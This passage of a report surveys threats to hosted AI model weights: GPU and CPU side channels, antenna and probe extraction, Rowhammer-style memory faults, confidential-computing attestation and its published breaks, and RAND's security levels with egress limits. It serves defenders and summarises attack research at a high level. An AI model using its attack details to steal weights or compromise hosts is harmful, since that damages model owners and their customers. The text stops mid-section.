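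That was enough to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.3%. For one model with 1.3 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues also estimated the length of replies of 30 to 100 tokens and were exactly right 97.4% of the time. The attack worked on the H100 and the newer H200 but not on two older GPUs, the A30 and A100.

A reply's length reveals much less than its text, though it can hint at the task. Summarization, for instance, usually involves a long prompt and a short reply. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim handles a fixed number of requests at a time, such as one. A busy provider combines many customers' requests, as vLLM does, which would probably make the length of any single reply much harder to measure.

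Some companies run models on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Recent Intel server chips have a unit called AMX that speeds up matrix multiplication. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) showed that AMX runs faster when more of the numbers are zero. A run of 1,000 multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles with no zeros and about 38,700 when all the numbers were zero.

Timing a model's responses to chosen inputs revealed which of its 64 weights were zero. The attack classified 60% of the weights correctly after 5 minutes and all of them after 50. The model had only one layer, and the attack did not reveal the values of the nonzero weights. This information would be most useful against a model whose developer had deliberately set many weights to zero to reduce computation.

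*GATEBLEED*, by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, exploits another property of the same unit. AMX powers down in stages when idle. An operation takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is awake, but waking it can take 20,000. An attacker whose program shares a processor core with a model can therefore tell how recently the model used AMX.

From the timing, Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell which of two subnetworks a model had used for a given input. They identified it every time when one subnetwork had at least eight more layers than the other, but did no better than guessing when the difference was two layers. They could also often tell whether a sentence had been in the training data, recognising 78% of the training sentences and wrongly flagging 16% of the others. Such a leak could matter a great deal for medical records or copyrighted books. But they had trained the model themselves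 on only 784 sentences and built it so that training examples mostly went to the smaller subnetwork. They describe the result as an upper bound.

### Attacks with an antenna or a probe

Radio emissions can reveal a model's design to someone who has no account on the machine. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack called ModelSpy on five types of NVIDIA GPU from two consumer generations, using 2,820 randomly generated network designs. An antenna small enough to hide in a bag picked up the emissions, and a trained program worked out the order of the layers and each layer's settings.

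ModelSpy got 94% of the layer settings right. It was still 81.7% accurate at five metres and worked through walls of wood, glass and concrete. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) gives its maximum range as six metres.

This is more impressive than picking one of 20 known models, since a network with only 16 layers can have about 5 trillion possible designs. Knowing the design also raised the success rate of a later attack, which altered inputs to make the model err, by 22.8%. But ModelSpy recovered no weights, and Xiao and colleagues list language models that run across several GPUs as an open challenge. Eavesdropping would probably also be much harder in a room full of similar servers than in an office with one computer.

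Researchers have had to get much closer to the hardware to recover weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) held a probe next to the chip of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer often built into other products. The first version of their attack used 15 million recordings, made over ten days, to recover a tiny network with two layers of five weights each.

They later attacked EfficientNet-B0, a real image-recognition network with about 5.3 million parameters. They recovered 9,564 parameters, or about 0.2% of the total, from its first two layers, using at most 20 million recordings. On a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from the first layer. In both cases they already knew the network's design and its inputs.

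BarraCUDA recovered weights from the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models mostly use Tensor Cores, which are specialised for matrix multiplication. These do more calculations at once, so each weight is harder to isolate. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with BarraCUDA, showed that Tensor Cores leak weights too. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. About 100,000 recordings were enough on average, compared with about 300,000 in BarraCUDA's test on the same type of board.

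Kraken also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. The model ran on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, with an antenna a metre away behind glass. The researchers looked for a single weight in each of three matrices and assumed they already knew the seven weights before it. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first out of 5,106 possible values in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. This is good evidence that weights leak at a distance, but Horvath and colleagues say exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

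### Whether anyone could copy a large model this way

The table compares these results with the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, whose file takes up 140 GB.

| Attack | Hardware | Weights recovered | The same number as a share of 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | 9,564 | 1 in 7.3 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 | 1 in 220 million |
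| Kraken, with a probe | Jetson Orin Nano | 288 | 1 in 240 million |
| Kraken, at one metre | RTX 4090 | 1 of the 3 it looked for | 1 in 70 billion |
| THOR | Intel server processor | Only whether each of 64 was zero | 1 in 1.1 billion |

For the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in the first section, even the best of these results would amount to 1 weight in 290 million. At THOR's rate of 76.8 weights an hour, it would also take about 100,000 years to find out which of 70 billion weights were zero.

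The comparison is a little unfair to BarraCUDA, because an attacker would not have to start again for every weight. Horváth and colleagues expect that recovering more layers would not take more recordings, so computing power would be the main limit.

Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University wrote in April 2026 that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters, and that recovering them directly may be impossible. His post appeared on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of ACM SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. Rakin helped develop DeepSteal, an attack that, according to Dizani and colleagues, used memory faults to leak some of a model's weights.

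Rakin thinks attackers should aim for coarser facts, such as how many weights are zero or how heavily the developer rounded them. Those facts wouldn't give an attacker the weights, but they could help with distillation, which means training another model to behave like the original. The companies accused of distillation seem to do it without this information.

In November 2023, NVIDIA classified BarraCUDA as a low-severity issue and advised users to prevent physical access to secure systems. The attack had recovered only the ten-weight network by then, so the rating is weak evidence about the severity of the later results.

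The BarraCUDA researchers have not replied to the rating directly, but they treat the threat as more serious in their later paper. They write that extracting a full model would take more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or state could get enough. They were discussing EfficientNet-B0 on a small board, and a 70-billion-parameter model is about 13,000 times as large. They also expect attacks on bigger GPUs to require more resources. Their view is therefore compatible with Rakin's, because a state might be able to extract a few million weights from a device in its own laboratory even if nobody can extract 70 billion from a running service.

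An attacker may not need all of a model's weights, which is the best argument for taking weight extraction more seriously. Horvath and colleagues point out in the Kraken paper that many developers start from an openly released model and train only a small set of extra weights with a method called LoRA. Anyone can download the open model, so only the extra weights are secret. But if these came to 0.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, an attacker would still have to recover 70 million weights, about 7,300 times as many as BarraCUDA did. The shortcut also doesn't work against a company that trained its own model from scratch.

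A large hosted model runs on many GPUs at once in a guarded building and mixes many customers' requests, all obstacles that these tests did not include. Kraken's probe attack also required choosing the network's inputs, which does not work for language models because they first convert each token into a fixed list of numbers.

A side channel could also help an intruder send stolen data out, but only in small amounts. Gu and colleagues showed that two cooperating programs in separate MIG partitions could pass messages at up to 1.57 kilobits a second. At that speed, sending a password would take a fraction of a second, and sending the 140 GB model would take about 23 years.

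Published evidence suggests that nobody can copy a large hosted model through a side channel today. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but an insider who could hold a probe against a company's GPU for days would probably find it easier to copy the model file. The risk is more realistic for models inside products such as cars and cameras, because an attacker can buy the product and take it apart.

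### Memory faults that damage a model or take over its host

A fault attack causes hardware errors. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of tightly packed cells. Repeatedly reading one row can disturb the neighbouring rows and flip their bits, even if those rows belong to another user. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

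Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to cause such flips in GPU memory. They used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and showed that one user of a shared GPU could damage another user's model. According to SecurityBrief Asia, a single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to as little as 0.1%. All five of the well-known image-recognition networks the researchers tested were vulnerable.

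One bit can do this much damage because of how computers store fractions. A few of the bits in a 16-bit number, called the exponent, set its size. Changing the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and overwhelms the other values in the calculation.

This is sabotage rather than theft, and it is easy to notice because users will soon complain about a model that gets almost everything wrong. It is also much cruder than the backdoors in the previous section. A checksum of the stored file would miss the damage, but reloading the model would repair it.

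A second attack from the University of Toronto, described in heise online's *GPUBreach*, had far worse effects. It corrupts the GPU's page tables, which control what memory each program can use. On an A6000, an ordinary program could then read and write anything in the GPU's memory. By also exploiting flaws in NVIDIA's driver, the researchers took full control of the host. The attack worked with the IOMMU on, which limits the parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GeForge, a related attack by other researchers, took over the host only with the IOMMU off.

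GPUBreach matters more for stealing weights than any of the antenna attacks, which have to recover weights one at a time from a faint signal.

Opinions differ on how urgent the problem is. The researchers told NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and Microsoft about it in November 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026). Google paid them $600. heise online compares this with the $43,000 Google has paid for serious flaws in Chrome, and concludes that the company does not consider the danger particularly high.

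The usual protection against memory faults is error correction, or ECC, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can repair one flipped bit and detect two. This was enough to stop GPUHammer and GPUBreach. In August 2026, however, a Toronto team published GPUThor, which causes bit flips faster than ECC can handle them. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that on each of four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, GPUThor let an ordinary program take control of the host with ECC switched on.

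CyberInsider reports 387 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and two that it "repaired" to the wrong value without any warning. If a silent error like this changed a model's weights, the owner would have no error report to investigate. An attacker could also disrupt the service, since the attack made an A6000 reset about once every two hours.

It is unclear how far this threatens the largest models. The GPUs that serve them mostly use HBM, a different kind of memory, and the researchers found no bit flips in HBM or in the newer GDDR7. But the GPUThor paper says, according to a report cited by The Next Web, that an attacker could still take over a host with an A100, a server GPU that uses HBM and a similar kind of error correction. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and NVIDIA had not resolved the conflict when the article appeared. So far, there is strong evidence of danger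 to shared workstation cards but only weak evidence of danger to the servers that run the most valuable models.

### Defences and what they cost

Some defences remove the signal that the attacker measures. Dizani and colleagues found that keeping AMX powered on mostly removes THOR's timing differences but uses 2.59% to 12.33% more power. Kalyanapu and colleagues report a similar overhead, of up to 12%, for defences against their own attack. The computer maker Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious versions of that attack.

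Timing leaks on GPUs are harder to remove. Kim and colleagues suggest giving every program turns of equal length, so that an attacker learns nothing from the lengths. They also consider restricting the functions that measure time, but warn that attackers may find other clocks. NVIDIA told them that such attacks are difficult to eliminate without a large loss of performance, and recommended MIG or confidential computing for sensitive work. Gu and colleagues' results weaken the case for MIG, though MIG still blocks the time-slice attack and leaves an attacker with much less to observe.

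NVIDIA advises customers to guard against memory faults by using ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. ECC uses some memory and reduces speed somewhat, but it is worth having because it forces an attacker to cause far more bit flips. The GPUThor researchers suggest treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. Healthy memory rarely produces such a rise, so this alarm should suffer less from the base-rate problem than most. The researchers say no software patch can provide a complete fix, so that will have to wait for new hardware.

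Defending against antennas and probes requires physical protection. Horváth and colleagues say that metal shielding would prevent attackers from picking up the leak at a distance. ModelSpy worked through ordinary walls, so a company that wants to hide a model's design should also control the rooms next to its servers. Shielding helps less when the attacker can open the machine. Software can then hide the weights by mixing random numbers into the calculations or changing their order, but Horváth and colleagues note that this slows the model down. These software defenses make more sense for a camera that anyone can buy and open than for a server in a locked building.

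The most effective defence against other customers' programs is not to share a GPU with them, which stops them from timing the victim's work or flipping bits in its memory. A customer who keeps a GPU busy a quarter of the time pays about four times as much for the same work if nobody else can use it. A large model fills its GPUs anyway, so its owner pays almost nothing extra to avoid sharing.

Exclusive use does not protect a company from hostile code that it installs itself. A malicious package or model file could run a fault attack from inside. On the four cards where GPUThor succeeded, such an attack could let even a program with few privileges take over the host, which is another reason to load unfamiliar files in isolation.

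## Whether hardware isolation protects a model on a breached host

Confidential computing can stop an intruder who controls the host from reading a model's weights, and a well-configured model often loses only a few per cent of its speed. The protection doesn't help if the intruder gets into the serving software inside the protected area. It is also much weaker against people who can physically reach the server, including the operator's staff in a rented data centre.

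### How the key to the weights reaches the server

The protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, or confidential VM. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that AMD designed its version on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. The hypervisor still starts the VM and gives it processor time, but it can't read the VM's memory. With AMD's chips, the process works like this:

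1. The host starts the VM. A small security processor inside the main chip creates an encryption key for it, and the chip encrypts whatever the VM writes to its private memory. The host never receives the key.
2. The security processor measures the VM's starting software by calculating a checksum of it.
3. The VM requests an attestation report containing this measurement. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD fixed in the chip during manufacture.
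4. The model owner's key service checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the value for the approved software. If both are correct, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and begins to answer requests.

The owner can pay another company to check the attestation. Spectro Cloud describes an arrangement in which Fortanix, a security company, does this and releases the keys.

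The hardware also checks whether the host has swapped pieces of the VM's memory or restored old contents. Without these checks, a hostile host could silently corrupt the computation even though the memory is encrypted. The customer's encrypted connection also has to end inside the VM, because otherwise an intruder at the gateway could copy every prompt.

### How GPUs joined the scheme

A protected CPU was of limited use for large models as long as the weights lost their protection when they reached the GPU. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA shipped its first GPU with a confidential mode, the H100, in 2023.

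*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how GPU confidential computing works with Intel's TDX. The GPU starts in a confidential state and produces its own attestation report. The processor and the GPU then encrypt everything they send each other. The data passes through ordinary shared memory, where the host can read only the encrypted form. On newer GPUs, the links between GPUs in the same server are encrypted too.

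The VM has to check the GPU's report before sending the GPU anything. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attestation for large models, notes that the VM should not trust a GPU by default, because the host decides which device to attach.

Outsiders can't easily check how well NVIDIA built this system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) call it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They had to reconstruct its design, and reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

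### What an intruder can still do

The table takes the four things that an intruder might want from a hosted model and assumes that the hardware works as designed.

| What the intruder wants | If the intruder controls the host's operating system or hypervisor | If the intruder controls the serving software inside the confidential VM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free use of the hardware | Possible, by shutting the model down and running something else | Possible |
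| Prompts | Blocked, apart from side-channel leaks | Possible |
| Altering the model | Blocked | Possible while the software runs |
| Copying the weights | Blocked | Possible, if the intruder can get them out of the network |

This is a large improvement over an ordinary server, where either kind of control usually gives the intruder everything. But the attack in the last column is realistic. The NEAR AI intruder got in through the serving software and could have watched requests even in the company's confidential mode, because encrypted memory doesn't protect data from the program that is supposed to read it.

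Tampered packages are a similar problem, because the measurement, like any checksum, reveals only changes made after the company approved the software. If the approved software already contained a malicious package, the key service will still release the key. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". The measurement also doesn't cover packages the VM downloads later.

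Attestation also can't show that no information leaks. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) warns that the host may learn about prompts from timing, memory use or the number of packets sent. Neither attestation nor hardware isolation keeps the service running, since the host can stop the VM at any time.

The owner's accounts remain a weak point, since whoever controls the key service can make it release the key to other software. Confidential computing therefore makes the key service much more important to protect, though the service is a smaller system than a fleet of GPU servers.

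### How much it slows a model down

In early measurements, confidential computing only slightly slowed NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported an overhead below 7% for most queries. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that throughput on H100s fell by 4% to 8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs.

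Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Anonym, part of Mozilla, got worse results in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, which tested two models on a rented H100. Output fell 15.0% and 17.5% below normal speed. They report these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the difference by the slower speed. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive. They advise operators of similar single-GPU systems to start by reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity.

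The study by Asad and Grunseid helps explain why such figures vary so much. They ran the same models with protection on and off, using the same server with eight B200 GPUs from the newer Blackwell generation.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| One GPU, standard serving software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, software patched for confidential mode | Usually under 1% |
| Four GPUs, replies of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
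| Eight GPUs, replies of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, replies of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 11–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The GPU's own calculations are almost as fast as before. Most of the cost comes from communication, and part of that is avoidable. Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the serving software did this about 185 times for every step of producing tokens. That adds

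185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

to a step that normally takes 4.5 ms, so the server produces about a third fewer tokens per second. Software that bundles the work into fewer pieces avoids most of this. Encrypting traffic between GPUs has a cost that software can't remove, but it can be small if the GPUs don't exchange much data.

A provider needs about 3% more GPUs to make up for a 3% loss of output, but 54% more to make up for a 35% loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low loss figures, but they published the bad results along with the good ones. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

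Brundage's objection in early 2025, that the available features could not handle models of the size companies use, is now only partly true. The B200 tests included a model with 397 billion parameters. The 1.56 TB model from the first section would still need at least two such servers, since the eight GPUs in one server have about 1.46 TB of usable memory in total (183 GB each). Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to take a slower route through the processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slowdown. A newer standard for attaching devices to confidential VMs could allow direct transfers, but the hardware they tested did not support it yet.

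Running a model entirely on a protected CPU avoids the GPU's complications but is often too slow. For an 8-billion-parameter model, *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* reports about 11 seconds per request on a CPU and 0.4 seconds on a confidential GPU. At that speed the CPU handles about five requests a minute, which is enough to summarise documents overnight but not to run a busy chat service.

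### Services that rely on it in 2026

Most companies that sell this protection promise to keep customers' data private. Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for businesses, in September 2026. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the company says neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can check that the software doesn't log or export anything. This matters because a measurement is useful to a customer only if someone trustworthy has examined the software it identifies.

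NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal is aimed more directly at protecting weights. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced it on 21 October to let developers of leading models use other companies' dedicated servers while protecting both the model and the data. A developer could then rent more computers without giving their owner a readable copy of the model's weights.

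Other companies are at earlier stages. In June, the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet and its partner Acompany announced a successful trial on H200 GPUs. Cloud Watch's *さくらインターネットとAcompany、ソブリンAIの実現に向け国内データセンターのGPU環境を利用したAI処理の検証に成功* (2026) reports that they ran a model while hiding the work from the data centre's operator. This shows that the system runs, but not that it would resist an attack. In September, the data-storage company Vast Data launched a confidential computing service, according to Gillin's *Vast Data launches confidential computing service for sensitive workloads* (2026).

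### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Sellers often promise that the protection holds even if an intruder fully controls the host. An article on Wombatech (2025) criticises "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among companies that use the technology. The attacks below partly support that criticism. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program. DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of server memory.

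| Attack | Affected systems | Access needed | What it exposed | Chip maker's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | The server's motherboard | Protected memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | The server's memory | A key that signs attestation reports | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | The server's memory, and control of its operating system | Encryption and attestation keys | Out of scope |
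| Fabricked (2026) | Some AMD Zen 5 chips | Control of the host's firmware | Protected memory, and forged attestation | Fixes released or planned |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | The secret behind the chip's attestation | No further action |
| TDXRay (2026) | Three generations of Intel Xeon | Control of the host's operating system | Customers' prompts | Developers can prevent it in their own software |

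Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail require physical access but little money. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, puts the cost of the device at less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap. TEE.fail costs about $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer of blockchain systems. The essay gives an attack time of about 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes.

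TEE.fail is the most worrying of the three for hosted models because it undermines attestation. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can use the stolen keys to bypass NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any protection. If an owner's key service accepted a forged report, it would send the decryption key to a machine that can read the weights.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that, for the same reason, AMD plans no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces firmware updates from December 2025, as an extra layer of defence, for another flaw that required physical access. The essay argues that no update can repair the weakness behind TEE.fail, because it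 lies in the memory-encryption hardware.

The other attacks matter more on a breached host, since an intruder could carry them out remotely. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked let a malicious cloud host silently read a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports. Weights pass through that memory on their way to the GPU. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes the danger more narrowly, as a possible loss of integrity, and rates its severity at 5.9 out of 10. The bulletin lists fixes, so model owners should release keys only to machines that have installed them.

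On the oldest SEV-SNP chips, AMD's EPYC Milan, an attestation report can't prove that the firmware is up to date. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which these chips derive their attestation keys. Anyone who has it can forge a report for any firmware version, including a fully updated one. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a vulnerability that was already public. This is not very reassuring, since that older flaw is in a part of the chip that AMD can't update. Avoiding Milan is the safest course for owners of valuable weights.

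*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious host can reconstruct users' prompts without reading any encrypted memory directly. The attack exposed prompts rather than model weights. *OTRO* (2026) describes the reconstructed prompts as more than 90% similar to the originals. Protecting the GPU doesn't help, because the leak occurs on the CPU before the model runs. Hornetz and colleagues warned six companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI: Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

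Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the protected area can prevent the leak if developers follow its guidance. Hornetz and colleagues built such a defence for one model's tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, and found the slowdown acceptable. AMD's *TDXRay* says that leaks of this type are known and fall outside AMD's guarantees. Both companies leave it to the developers of serving software to prevent the leak, and a customer would find it hard to tell whether they have.

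The Unmitigated Risk timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. AMD's newest chips can hide even the encrypted data from the hypervisor, which should block software attacks of this kind, but Shen and Qin note that TEE.fail bypasses that protection through physical access.

The technology's security thus depends on chips and firmware in which people keep finding flaws. Google, which reviewed version 1.5 of TDX, notes that earlier reviews by Intel, Microsoft and Google found several vulnerabilities in it. Brundage's second worry, that nobody had tested these features enough to rely on them against serious attackers, therefore still seems right. A patched system is much harder to attack than an ordinary server, but a company shouldn't use it as the only protection for its most valuable weights.

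### Whether physical attacks can be out of scope in a rented data centre

The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters very little to the model's owner when an intruder comes in over the network, because a remote intruder can't attach a device to a memory chip. The thieves who copied prompts from inference providers in 2026 didn't need physical access to the servers.

Physical attacks matter much more if the model's owner doesn't trust the operator. In most clouds, one company runs both the hypervisor and the building. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP's design assumes this company won't attack the hardware, but treats the software it runs as untrusted. This makes sense if the owner fears that hackers will break into the cloud provider's systems. It doesn't support the promise that a cloud provider can't see a customer's data, because a provider willing to tamper with its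 own servers might be able to.

Good physical security makes such tampering difficult. According to the blockchain developer's essay, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical controls. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, fit it to a working server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know. Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, argues that no provider would order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. In her view, confidential computing is mainly useful for making it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data.

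These are good reasons to expect that physical attacks in large data centres will be rare. They are weaker for a small provider with few guards, or when an insider needs only 15 minutes alone with a server. A government could also order an operator to cooperate and keep quiet. The equipment's $1,000 price is no obstacle, since GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Protection against such an attack therefore depends mostly on the guards and the operator's honesty.

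The essay also points out that good guards at one site aren't enough, because a standard attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running particular software but not where the chip is. In the WireTap attack, researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain project's test network and received one of its secrets. The security of a key service that accepts a report from any genuine chip therefore depends on the physical security of every site that has such a chip.

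A better rule is to accept only machines that a known operator vouches for. The large clouds differed on this when the essay appeared:

- **Google** had no signature tying a TDX or SEV-SNP machine to its own data centres, though work on one was reportedly under way.
- **Microsoft** did provide such a signature, but customers could not confirm that the layer of Microsoft software beneath their own matched its published source code.
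- **Amazon** signed its reports too. Its system, Nitro, doesn't encrypt memory in the way that Intel's and AMD's do, so it offers no protection against an Amazon insider with physical access.

Intel has published a standard way for any operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, though the tools for using it were not yet available. Such a signature would let a model's owner reject a report from a chip in someone else's laboratory, but it would not show that the operator has not tampered with its own servers. An owner who can't accept that risk also needs to control the building, or at least have its own people guard the machines that hold the weights.

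## What it would take to keep weights from a state-backed thief

A company would need more than control of the building to keep its weights from a capable state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect weights fully against such a thief, and the first draft of a standard for doing so requires cutting the model off from the internet. A company that offers its model to the public can't do that, but it can make theft slower, more expensive and easier to notice. The main dispute is over how much research speed it should give up to do so.

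### RAND's attackers and security levels

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials. The report describes 38 attack routes in nine groups. RAND included a route only if it found a real case of that attack or a similar one, or if experts said such attacks were already happening or likely. Eight of the routes are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals won't be ready for them.

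RAND also defined five classes of attacker and a security level to match each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor login, regular updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
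| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow interfaces to the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few outside suppliers |

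The top two levels differ mainly in how badly a state wants the model. The leading state groups can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but even the strongest states run only a handful of top-priority ones.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may already know several secret flaws. An attacker with an even chance of getting through each layer would have a 25% chance of getting through two layers, 6% for four and 0.4% for eight. This works only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account can switch off five of the eight layers, those five count as one, which leaves four.

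The security levels are based on expert judgement rather than measured results, and the experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL1 and SL2 are therefore fairly reliable advice, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

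RAND wants companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, since most other protections depend on knowing where the copies are. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company cuts the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

A narrow interface eases this conflict. Researchers can query a model, fine-tune it or study its internal activity through software that gives them no way to copy the weights. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would also ban interactive programming on machines that can read the weights, and allow those machines to run only code that the company has already tested and signed.

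Both RAND and the draft standard also require more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Nevo's example of 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of leaking the weights, shows how much this could help. If any one of them can take the weights alone, the chance that the group includes a leaker is 64%. If a theft takes two people, the group has to include at least two leakers, and the chance of that is

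1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49 ≈ 26%.

With only five such employees, the chance falls from about 10% to 0.4%. Cutting the number of people and requiring two approvals therefore work much better together than either does alone.

The real benefit is probably smaller, because an agency that has recruited one employee can try to recruit another, and a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. Thiergart and colleagues want technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. At least one of the two must belong to the most carefully vetted group of staff.

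That group is the highest of five tiers. Vetting starts with basic checks and rises to interviews with the employee and people who know them, and the company monitors the upper tiers more closely. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the strongest imitation of a government clearance that a private company can manage, but they leave open whether it is strong enough.

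### What an egress limit buys

With an egress limit in place, stealing a model over the network takes at least the file's size in bits divided by the allowed speed. A 140 GB model is 1.12 trillion bits, so the theft would take at least 1,120 seconds (about 19 minutes) at 1 gigabit per second, or 112,000 seconds (about 31 hours) at 10 megabits per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | 140 GB model | 1.56 TB model |
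| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 14 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 13 days | 144 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 130 days | 4 years |

A moderate limit gives staff time to notice the theft and cut the connection. Thirty-one hours is enough if an alarm reaches somebody at night or on a Sunday, but not if nobody looks until Monday. Spies stay hidden for a median of 122 days in Mandiant's cases, so even the 14 days in the table would usually be too short to catch them. A very tight limit can work even if nobody notices the theft, because a model that takes four years to copy will probably be worth very little by the time the thief has all of it.

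But the same connection also has to carry the replies. If a token is about four bytes of text and each customer receives 100 tokens a second, 10 megabits per second is enough for about 3,100 replies at once, ignoring overhead. A service that sends 310,000 replies at once needs a full gigabit per second. If the company can't account for 1% of that traffic, a thief could have 10 megabits per second to use, which is again enough to steal the smaller model in 31 hours.

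These numbers help explain what RAND calls a heated debate among its experts. Some considered output limits extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others said they don't work and would badly harm legitimate use. Both could be right about different systems, since a research cluster that sends out a few summaries a day can accept a limit that would shut down a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies or combining results before sending them.

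An egress limit buys nothing in several situations:

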